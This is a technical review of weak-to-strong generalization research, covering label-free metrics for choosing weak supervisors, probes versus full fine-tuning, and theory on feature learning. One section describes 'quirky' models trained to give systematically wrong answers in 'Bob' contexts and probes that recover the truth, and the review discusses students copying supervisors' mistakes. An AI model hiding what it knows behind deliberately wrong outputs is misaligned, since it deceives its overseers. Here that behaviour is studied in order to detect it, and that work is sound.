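The 150 molecular transformers all have two layers but differ in width (64, 128 or 256) and in the number of passes over the pretraining data (1 to 50). The 28 language models range from about 60 million to 774 million weights and include GPT-2, Pythia-70M and several versions of T5.

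Xue and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between the metric and the student's error on all eight data sets. The result for the language models is the most surprising because the theory covers squared error and linear heads on fixed representations, while this experiment used classification and changed every layer of both models.

The metric did worse when Xue and colleagues used last-layer embeddings for the language models instead of activation maps. They suggest that fine-tuning involves complicated interactions between layers, which the last layer alone doesn't capture.

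The metric was also a better predictor than model size. Some molecular transformers of width 64 were better supervisors than some of width 128, probably because they had trained for longer. Among the language models with smaller activation maps, the student's error correlated strongly with the metric but poorly with both the size of the map and the number of dimensions left after the variance cut-off.

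*A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* reports a similar finding about size in a different task, predicting whether a stronger model will answer a question correctly. For each of 15 open models, it trains a small probe to make this prediction from the model's embedding of the question. How well the embeddings matched the stronger model's pattern of correct answers mattered more than the open model's size.

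Size is a weak baseline, though. The supervisor's own accuracy is a more natural one, and a researcher can usually measure it because the supervisor was trained on true labels. Xue and colleagues don't compare their metric with supervisor accuracy. A better weak representation should lower both the supervisor's error and the metric, so the correlations may largely reflect that good supervisors produce good students. The supervisors also varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. For example, one of the 22 embedding models averages fixed word vectors, and almost any sensible measure would rank it low.

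The experiments also don't test whether $P_s$ can predict how results vary across strong models, because the strong model never changes within an experiment. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the kind of data that such a test would need. It keeps a weak supervisor such as Pythia-1B fixed and fine-tunes strong models from successive pretraining checkpoints. Strong models from early checkpoints did poorly. Accuracy improved at later checkpoints and then levelled off, though it fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Computing $P_s$ at each checkpoint would show whether it follows the same pattern as accuracy.

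### A version based on tangent features

Xue and colleagues suggest the neural tangent kernel as a more principled source of representations. This version would use each input's tangent features as $h(x)$ in both models and leave the other steps unchanged.

The activation map gives a crude approximation to the tangent kernel. Its kernel adds up similarities between activations, but the tangent kernel first multiplies each of these by a similarity between gradients. A last-layer kernel also leaves out the earlier layers, which may be why it did worse for full fine-tuning.

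The NTK version should therefore weight layers better, since each would count according to its effect on the output. It would also make the pooling rule and the layer normalisation unnecessary. These advantages depend on fine-tuning staying close to linear.

The tangent features depend on the choice of output. In their language-model experiment, Xue and colleagues replaced the final layer with a new linear head. If that head started at zero, the tangent features would reduce to last-layer activations. If it started at random values, the kernel would depend on which values were drawn. Training the head as a probe first, as Malladi and colleagues did, requires labels. Another option is to ask a yes-or-no question and use the difference between the two answers' scores, as long as the real training run does the same.

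With such a question, the pretrained models already give non-zero outputs, which changes the formula. Under the linear approximation, the strong model's starting output affects the student and the ceiling equally, so it cancels. The weak model's starting output, $f_w^0$, remains:

$$\text{PredGap} \approx \left\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\,(y - f_w^0)\right\rVert^2 .$$

The constant $C$ in the bound then becomes the weak model's average squared error before fine-tuning. This error differs between supervisors, so the norm alone would no longer be enough to rank them.

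The main difficulty is computation. One gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so gradients for 5,000 texts would take 140 terabytes. Randomly projecting each gradient to 10,000 numbers would reduce the total to 200 megabytes, but computing the gradients would still require a backward pass for each text. The strong model's kernel requires the most computation, but it can be reused for every candidate supervisor. Using gradients for only a small set of LoRA weights would reduce the computation further. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) computes tangent kernels for two models with 8 billion weights during LoRA training, so the computation is feasible for models of this size.

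No published study appears to have computed an NTK version of the metric. The closest relative comes from Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, who propose predicting the success of ordinary fine-tuning from the kernel before training. Their measure is

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max} + \sigma}{\lambda_{\min} + \sigma},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues and $\sigma$ is a regularisation constant. It describes a single model, so it can't show which of a supervisor's errors a student would copy.

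### A version based on concept directions

Xue and colleagues also suggest using directions for particular concepts, such as honesty, so that the metric applies to tasks on one topic. Nobody appears to have published this version either. To compute it, one would find a few concept directions in each model, replace $h(x)$ with the activation's dot products with those directions, and continue from step 3.

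With one direction per model, very little regularisation and scores that average zero, the norm simplifies to

$$\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert_{\text{op}} = \sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' concept scores. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.44, and a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.80. So this version would measure whether the two models agree about which texts are honest.

It should remove the problem in the sentiment example, because the weak model would no longer be penalized for a topic it can't represent. It would also take little compute. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the usual contrast between honest and dishonest instructions as its example, but this contrast might not work on a weak supervisor such as Pythia-70M, which can barely follow instructions. Labelled examples of honest and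 dishonest text would be safer, but the metric would then need concept labels.

More seriously, the reduced representation could hide the errors that matter. If the supervisor tends to mark long answers as honest, the full strong model could copy this mistake, but a representation that contains only honesty scores does not include length.

A better design might keep both full representations and use the concept only in place of the labels. Let $c$ be the list of the strong model's concept scores for the $N$ inputs. The metric would then be

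$$\frac{\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\,c\rVert}{\lVert c\rVert} .$$

This metric estimates the gap for one concept instead of the worst case, and still counts every error the student can express. But it is only as accurate as the scores. If the strong model's honesty direction actually tracks confidence, the metric will predict results for the wrong task.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Better representations can't remove every limit on a label-free metric. Li and Cai prove this with their coin-toss example, in which $u$, $z$ and $v$ are each +1 or −1 and the student can't express $v$. The full version adds a second supervisor. The table shows how the error changes from supervisor to student in the two possible worlds.

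| Supervisor | Student learns | If the truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ | If the truth is $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2u+z+v$ | $2u+z$ | 3.25 → 4.25 (gain −1) | 11.25 → 8.25 (gain 3) |
| $-2u+z-v$ | $-2u+z$ | 11.25 → 8.25 (gain 3) | 3.25 → 4.25 (gain −1) |

Each supervisor has a gain of −1 in one world and 3 in the other. Only the true labels differ between the worlds, so any label-free metric gives the same value in both and must predict the wrong sign for the gain in at least one.

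The table also shows why a large gain is a poor reason to choose a supervisor. In each world, the supervisor with a gain of 3 produces a student with an error of 8.25, while the one with a gain of −1 produces a student with an error of 4.25.

Mixing the two supervisors' labels works better than using either alone, but the best mixture also depends on the world. In the first world, weights of 5/8 on the first supervisor and 3/8 on the second reduce the student's error to 2. In the second world, the best weights are reversed. Using the wrong world's mixture gives an error of 3. An equal mixture gives 2.25 in both worlds, and Li and Cai prove that no method without the true labels can guarantee a smaller error.

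The example doesn't contradict Xue and colleagues' theorem, because the example lets supervisors make any errors, while the theorem assumes the supervisor is a linear head trained on true labels. If those labels changed sign, the supervisor's predictions would too, so unlabelled data would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

Li and Cai also study supervisors of this kind. If the training rule is known exactly and is of a standard linear type, the part of the truth that the supervisors could learn can be recovered from the supervisors' predictions, but the part that none of them could learn cannot. Unlabelled data then determines every gain only if nothing the students learn overlaps with the unrecoverable part. Xue and colleagues' metric uses the worst case for that part.

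The correlations in the three experiments depend partly on regularities in ordinary models and tasks. Models with better pretraining tend to represent many useful properties better, so a worst-case measure is informative about a typical task. A new task could break this pattern without any sign of it in the unlabelled data.

### What a few clean labels add

The missing information is small. For a supervisor with predictions $g$ and a student with predictions $s$, the gain is

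$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] - \mathbb{E}[s^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(g-s)],$$

where $f$ is the truth and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. Unlabelled data gives the first two terms. Only the last one needs true labels, and it is a single number.

For the first supervisor in the example, the first two terms are 6 and 5, and $g - s$ is $v$. The gain is therefore $1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[fv]$, where $\mathbb{E}[fv]$ is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second. We can estimate $\mathbb{E}[fv]$ by averaging the product of each true label and $v$. Without noise, this product is always positive in the first world and always negative in the second, so one labelled example is enough to distinguish them. If the labels contain noise with a standard deviation of 3, averaging over a hundred examples gives a standard error of about 0.3, which is still small enough to distinguish 1 from −1.

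The closer the gain is to zero, the more labels it takes to determine its sign. Halving the distance from zero takes about four times as many labels, whatever the width of the student's representation. Checking many supervisors at once takes more labels only if their unknown terms differ. In Li and Cai's simulations, getting all the signs right 90 per cent of the time took 100 to 110 labels when the terms were identical, whether there were 2 or 256 supervisors. When the terms were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

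The formula for the gain holds for any student, but it requires the student's predictions. For a linear head on frozen activations, a researcher can get these in advance with little compute. For full fine-tuning, a researcher would have to approximate them, for example by applying $P_s$ to the weak labels, and any error in the chosen representation would carry over to the estimate. Li and Cai's results on mixing supervisors also assume a linear student, and all their experiments use synthetic data.

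*Trust Functions* (2026) uses clean labels to train a small network that predicts, from the weak model's internal representation, whether each weak label is correct. It then trains the strong model only on the labels with the highest scores. This improves the labels instead of predicting the result. However, a label's correctness doesn't fully determine its usefulness, because a student may filter out some errors by itself. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some.

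A small random sample of clean labels can also miss rare inputs. If one kind of input makes up 1 per cent of the data, a hundred random examples have a 37 per cent chance of containing none of it. The estimated gain could then look reliable even if the student copies serious errors on those inputs. It therefore makes sense to label some of them deliberately and check them separately.

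## Should weak labels train a probe or the whole strong model?

A researcher can use weak labels to train only a linear head on the frozen strong model's activations, or to fine-tune all the model's weights. Training only the head takes far less computation, because the model processes each text once and training then adjusts a few thousand numbers instead of billions. In experiments so far, fine-tuning has usually produced the more accurate student.

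### What freezing blocks

Freezing the strong model restricts the student to patterns a linear head can express. This can keep the student from learning the supervisor's mistakes, but it can also make the concept impossible to learn. Suppose $h(x)$ consists of three independent coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equal to +1 or −1.

- The true label is $a$, and the supervisor gets it right except when $b$ and $c$ are both +1, so 75 per cent of its labels are correct. Neither $b$ nor $c$ alone correlates with these labels, so the best-fitting linear head puts all its weight on $a$ and is always right. A fine-tuned student with enough data could learn the exception as well, and its accuracy would fall to 75 per cent.
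- The true label is +1 exactly when $b$ and $c$ have the same sign, and the supervisor makes no mistakes. No linear head can express this rule, but fine-tuning could build the product $bc$ inside the network and solve the task.

Freezing the strong model doesn't stop a probe from learning mistakes that are linear in $h(x)$. Burns and colleagues showed this with activations for science questions. Their supervisor was a probe on the first $k$ coordinates and their student was a probe on all of them, so the student could reproduce every prediction the supervisor made. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. When they trained the student on true labels, randomly flipped until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, it became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 coordinates. The student corrected the flips but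 ended up only about as accurate as that supervisor had been without them.

Freezing the strong model also leaves its other abilities unchanged, and probes for other concepts still work. Fine-tuning can damage both.

### Burns and colleagues' frozen heads

Most of Burns and colleagues' experiments in 2023 used full fine-tuning, but they repeated some with probing, keeping every layer of both models frozen. Fine-tuning gave better results, though the trends were similar. They used probing to try out ideas because it was much faster. Their confidence term first showed promise in the probing experiments, and so did bootstrapping, in which a chain of intermediate models passes labels from the weakest to the strongest. The supervisors in these experiments were also probes, so the two sets of experiments differ in their weak labels as well as in how the student learned.

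They also trained heads on frozen image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that is 56.6 per cent accurate on ImageNet photographs. The students were linear heads on two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. One student reached 60.7 per cent, against a ceiling of 63.7, and the other reached 64.2, against a ceiling of 74.9. A head on a frozen model can therefore clearly beat its supervisor if the representation is good, even when the model has never seen a label for the task.

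Raw accuracy on the same test set is a better way to compare a probe with fine-tuning than the performance gap recovered (PGR), because PGR is relative to each method's ceiling and a probe's ceiling is lower. Suppose the supervisor scores 65 per cent and the ceilings are 72 per cent for a probe and 82 per cent for fine-tuning. A probe that reaches 70 per cent has a PGR of 0.71, while a fine-tuned student that reaches 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.59, although it is more accurate.

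Fine-tuned students pick up the supervisor's mistakes as training continues. On the language tasks, using true labels to choose the best stopping point gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. Someone without true labels could only use the weak labels to choose when to stop.

Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. So a more flexible student doesn't necessarily copy more. How much it copies depends on how easy the mistakes are to learn. When Burns and colleagues added to each prompt a sentence that gave away the weak label, the average PGR of plain fine-tuning fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

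Burns and colleagues tried two ways of combining probing with fine-tuning, and neither improved on ordinary fine-tuning. First, they trained a probe and then all the layers, which is meant to keep fine-tuning from distorting the pretrained features. Second, they used LoRA to limit the changes to each layer. They describe these tests as preliminary and say they didn't tune the methods fully.

### Fine-tuning first, then probing

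The most interesting probing result comes from combining weak and true labels. Burns and colleagues compared three classifiers, each trained on true labels in its final stage, and averaged the results over some of their language tasks.

| Labels used to change the layers | Labels used to train the final classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | True | 72% |
| Weak | True | 78% |
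| True | True | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels raised the accuracy of a probe trained on true labels by 6 points, which is 60 per cent of the 10-point gap between probing and fine-tuning with true labels. The first two rows use the same kind of probe and labels, so the improvement must come from the activations. Fine-tuning on weak labels made the true concept easier to read with a linear probe, despite the errors in those labels.

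The 78 per cent was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student fine-tuned on weak labels alone. So the student's final activations supported better predictions than the student made, and some of the supervisor's influence must have affected how the last step used those activations. Burns and colleagues point to a similar finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), whose models gave very biased outputs after training on biased labels but still represented the right concept well.

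Part of the gain may arise because the researchers probed only the last layer. If a concept was already linear in a middle layer, fine-tuning could make it look more linear just by carrying it through to the last layer. Repeating the comparison at every layer would show whether fine-tuning made the concept more linear or only carried it forward.

The final probe was trained on true labels, so the 78 per cent isn't a weak-to-strong result. Using the original weak labels instead would probably achieve little, because the fine-tuned student already ends in a linear head fitted to those labels on the same activations, and training another would give roughly the same head. The second step needs a new source of information. Burns and colleagues suggest using probe-based weak-to-strong methods for this step. A small set of true labels might also work, but they didn't test how few would be enough.

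### EleutherAI's three uses of a probe

EleutherAI tested probes that used only weak labels. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the strong student was Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA. The fine-tuned student did better than the supervisor on all 21 informative datasets.

The team then trained two kinds of probe on the pretrained student's activations at layer 16 of 32, with the supervisor's predictions as labels. One was a logistic regression. The other was a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts from the labels of the 50 training texts with the most similar activations. They used the probes in three ways:

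- Prediction: apply the probe directly to the test texts.
- Filtering: drop the 10 per cent of training texts on which the probe disagrees most with the weak label, then fine-tune the student on the rest.
- Relabelling: replace the weak labels with the probe's predictions, then fine-tune the student on those.

All three did poorly compared with plain fine-tuning. They occasionally beat it on individual datasets but did badly on many others, and a few PGRs were below the range of the team's graph.

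A mediocre probe may not help when it is used to filter weak labels. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 weak labels are wrong and the filter drops 1,000. If 600 of the dropped labels are wrong, the error rate among the rest falls from 20 to 15.6 per cent. If only 200 are wrong, the error rate stays at 20 per cent and the student loses a tenth of its data. Because the probe learned from the same weak labels, it tends to reproduce the supervisor's systematic mistakes and to disagree with the labels on unusual texts, even though those labels may be correct.

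Filtering by the supervisor's own confidence has a similar weakness. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20 per cent of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were about 60 per cent accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80 per cent accurate.

### Could a better extraction have rescued the probes?

The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the poor results. EleutherAI tried earlier and later layers, different numbers of neighbours and different penalties, and found no combination that was obviously better. Middle layers did slightly better than the rest.

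The team didn't report varying the tokens, pooling, scaling or prompt. Scaling could matter a lot for the nearest-neighbour probe, since a few very large coordinates can determine which texts count as similar. Adding a question before reading the activations helped in Tillman and Mossing's experiments, but mostly when labels were scarce, and weak labels are usually plentiful.

Tangent features would be the most principled replacement, because a linear head on them approximates fine-tuning. For the same reason, such a probe would probably perform nearly as well as the fine-tuned student but no better, and it could copy many of the same mistakes. Better extraction might well have fixed the results on the worst datasets, but there is little reason to expect that it would have reversed the overall ranking.

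EleutherAI instead concludes that plain fine-tuning may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. In another experiment, the team used the trained student to relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain, which is consistent with that conclusion. But failed attempts to improve a method are weak evidence that it has reached its limit, particularly when only one pair of models was tested.

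*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is a later and more successful attempt at relabelling. A classifier predicts which questions the strong model can answer, and the student trains on the strong model's own answers to those. For the other questions, the student trains on weak labels smoothed over a graph of the examples. This improved results with Qwen models of 1.8 and 14 billion weights. Since the method changes both groups of labels, the overall gain doesn't show how much the smoothing contributed.

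### Quirky models, where probes did well

Probes did much better in an experiment that trained them on correct labels for easy questions only. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

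The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts, where the model's output was wrong. They measured success on a scale from 0, for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers (AUROC 0.53), to 1, for a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts (AUROC 0.87).

The best probe was a logistic regression on pairs of activations, one with the true answer appended and one with the false answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, which the researchers report as recovering 75 per cent of the gap. Ordinary logistic regression recovered 68 per cent and the mean difference 69 per cent.

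This is consistent with EleutherAI's results because the labels were different. Mallen and colleagues' probes were trained only on correct labels, so they only had to extend a correct rule to new cases. EleutherAI's probes had to learn the correct rule from labels that also reflected the supervisor's own rule. The quirky models had also just been trained on correct answers for Alice, which may have made the truth unusually easy for a probe to detect. A probe is therefore more promising when someone can identify a set of easy cases on which the supervisor is reliable.

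The choice of layer mattered more here than in EleutherAI's sweep. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's contexts, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose above-chance AUROC on familiar data was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's. Similarly, the last layers of a student fine-tuned on weak labels may represent the supervisor's answer while its middle layers still represent the truth. This is another reason to repeat Burns and colleagues' last-layer comparison at other layers.

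Probes recovered less of the gap when the researchers trained the quirky models with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. The share recovered fell from 0.68 to 0.57 for the mean difference and from 0.68 to 0.63 for logistic regression. Larger changes to the weights seem to have made the truth slightly harder for the probes to read.

### Theories in which the student's features change

Theories that assume fixed representations can't explain how fine-tuning on flawed labels makes a concept's representation more linear. A few recent theories allow features to change, but they cover only very simple networks and data.

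*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies inputs made of three patches, two with signals about the label and one with noise. Some signals are easy, like a dog's face in a photograph, and some are hard, like its tail. A hard signal can appear as a vector $\nu$ or as its opposite, $-\nu$, with the same label. The supervisor is linear, so any change that raises its score for $\nu$ lowers its score for $-\nu$, and its accuracy is no better than chance on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student has a layer of filters that respond only to positive inputs, so it can learn one filter for $\nu$ and another for $-\nu$.

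The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label these inputs correctly, and the student learns from the labels what the hard signal means. In the analogy, the supervisor recognises dogs by their faces, and the student learns from photographs that show both face and tail to recognise a dog from its tail alone.

Whether this works depends on the number of weak labels. With too few, the student memorises noise and keeps an error rate proportional to the share of hard-only inputs. Above a threshold, it still fits every weak label but makes almost no mistakes on new inputs. With far more labels, it first learns the true rule and predicts the correct label for training examples the supervisor mislabelled. Oh and colleagues prove that stopping training at this point gives a very low error. In their simulations,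 further training reduced the student's accuracy to about the supervisor's, though they haven't proved that this always happens.

They simulated all three cases with a supervisor that was 85.1 per cent accurate. With 75 weak labels, the student stayed close to the supervisor. With 2,000, it did better than the supervisor and stayed ahead. With 20,000, it came close to perfect accuracy early on and then got worse. A test on altered images of handwritten digits showed a weaker version of the pattern. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. But accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, and each size had only five runs.

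The student in this theory starts from random weights, so it has to learn the filters for the hard signal. A pretrained model might already have them. In that case, a head on the frozen model could learn from the same correctly labelled examples, and full fine-tuning would be unnecessary.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start with a student that has partial knowledge. The true reward is a sum of contributions from $K$ tasks,

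$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(\theta_k \cdot x),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the direction that matters for task $k$. Pretraining has taught the student a small subspace that contains each $\theta_k$, but not the direction itself. The supervisor has specialised in one task and already knows its direction almost exactly. Awano and Suzuki prove that many of the student's neurons for that task will align with the right direction. The number of training steps needed grows as $s^{3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace. It doesn't depend on the much larger dimension of the input.

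They also prove that the student keeps its features for the other tasks if those tasks have enough neurons or a small enough weight in the reward. Standard fine-tuning on true labels can overwrite features for tasks similar to the target. In a simulation with two tasks, weak-to-strong training brought the target task's neurons to an alignment of about 0.95 with the target and left the other task's neurons almost unchanged. Under standard fine-tuning, the other task's neurons drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target before the target task's own neurons had finished learning.

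This comparison of weak labels with true ones is unfair. The weak-to-strong student generates its own training inputs, nearly all of them inside the relevant subspace, and the algorithm transforms the supervisor's outputs before using them. Standard fine-tuning uses inputs from the whole space and untransformed labels. Much of the protection against forgetting comes from the choice of inputs, so training on the same inputs with true labels might also protect the features.

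The theorem also doesn't show that the student beats its supervisor at the supervisor's own task, because the supervisor's error limits how well the student can align. The student's advantage is that it learns the new direction while keeping its other knowledge. The analysis covers only the first layer, so it doesn't establish that the student's final predictions are good.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies a student that already knows a hard direction its supervisor couldn't learn, and only needs the supervisor to teach it an easy, specialised one. Training too long on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard direction, which couldn't happen if its representation were frozen.

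### What pretraining contributes

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines how much a student model must already have learned before weak labels can help. In the paper's theory, the student has to find one direction in a high-dimensional space, and the concept has no linear or quadratic trend that would help locate it. A randomly initialized student trained on a number of examples proportional to the dimension learns almost nothing, even from true labels.

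The theory represents pretraining as principal component analysis of unlabelled data. If the main direction in the data is close enough to the concept's direction, the student starts in a region where training moves it towards that direction. Its error then falls until the supervisor's bias prevents further improvement. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts within a small angle of the concept's direction. The limit is between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, depending on the network's activation function, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

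Oh and colleagues' student succeeds from a random initialization because their hard signal appears repeatedly alongside correct labels and is strong enough to learn from scratch. This is consistent with the pretraining theory, which assumes a concept that is much harder to find. Pretraining is therefore necessary for learning some concepts, but not for weak-to-strong gains in general.

The checkpoint experiments in the same paper cover 154 checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B's pretraining and 317 from OLMo-7B's. The students judged which responses people would find more helpful or more harmless. For roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student did not benefit from weak labels. The researchers also measured a linear probe's accuracy on the concept at each checkpoint. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the students' accuracy, and across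 the experiments it predicted their accuracy better than pretraining loss did.

This is useful evidence about frozen heads but weaker evidence about full fine-tuning. The reported student accuracies come from a linear head on a frozen model, so both measurements depend directly on how linear the concept is at that checkpoint, and we would expect them to correlate strongly. Fine-tuning every layer might succeed at earlier checkpoints, where the concept is present but not yet linear.

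Extra training that doesn't use the weak labels can also improve the representation. For the task of predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, Burns and colleagues first trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring all preferences, and then fine-tuned it on weak labels as usual. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. A natural next step would be to freeze the model after the text-only training and fit only a head to the weak labels, so that the supervisor's mistakes could not change the representation.

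### Comparisons on newer models

Few if any studies seem to compare the two routes directly on models from 2025 or 2026. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) covers 12 pairs of open models and 15 tasks, but it fine-tunes every student and studies how the gain relates to the similarity between supervisor and student. *Allspark* (2026) divides recent methods into those that update the strong model and those that keep it frozen. The frozen methods it describes mostly guide the model while it writes, for example by using a weak critic to prompt a revision. They don't train a probe on its activations.

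A useful comparison would use the same weak labels and the same strong model for both methods, try several layers and pooling rules for the probe, and make every choice without true labels. It should report both overall accuracy and accuracy on the cases the supervisor got wrong, since the latter shows which student copied more of the supervisor's mistakes.

Until someone runs that experiment, fine-tuning with early stopping is the better default when accuracy matters most. A head on the frozen model is also worth training because it takes so little compute. The head is the better choice when the model has to stay unchanged, or when a probe trained on a few true labels shows that the concept is already nearly linear in the model's representations.
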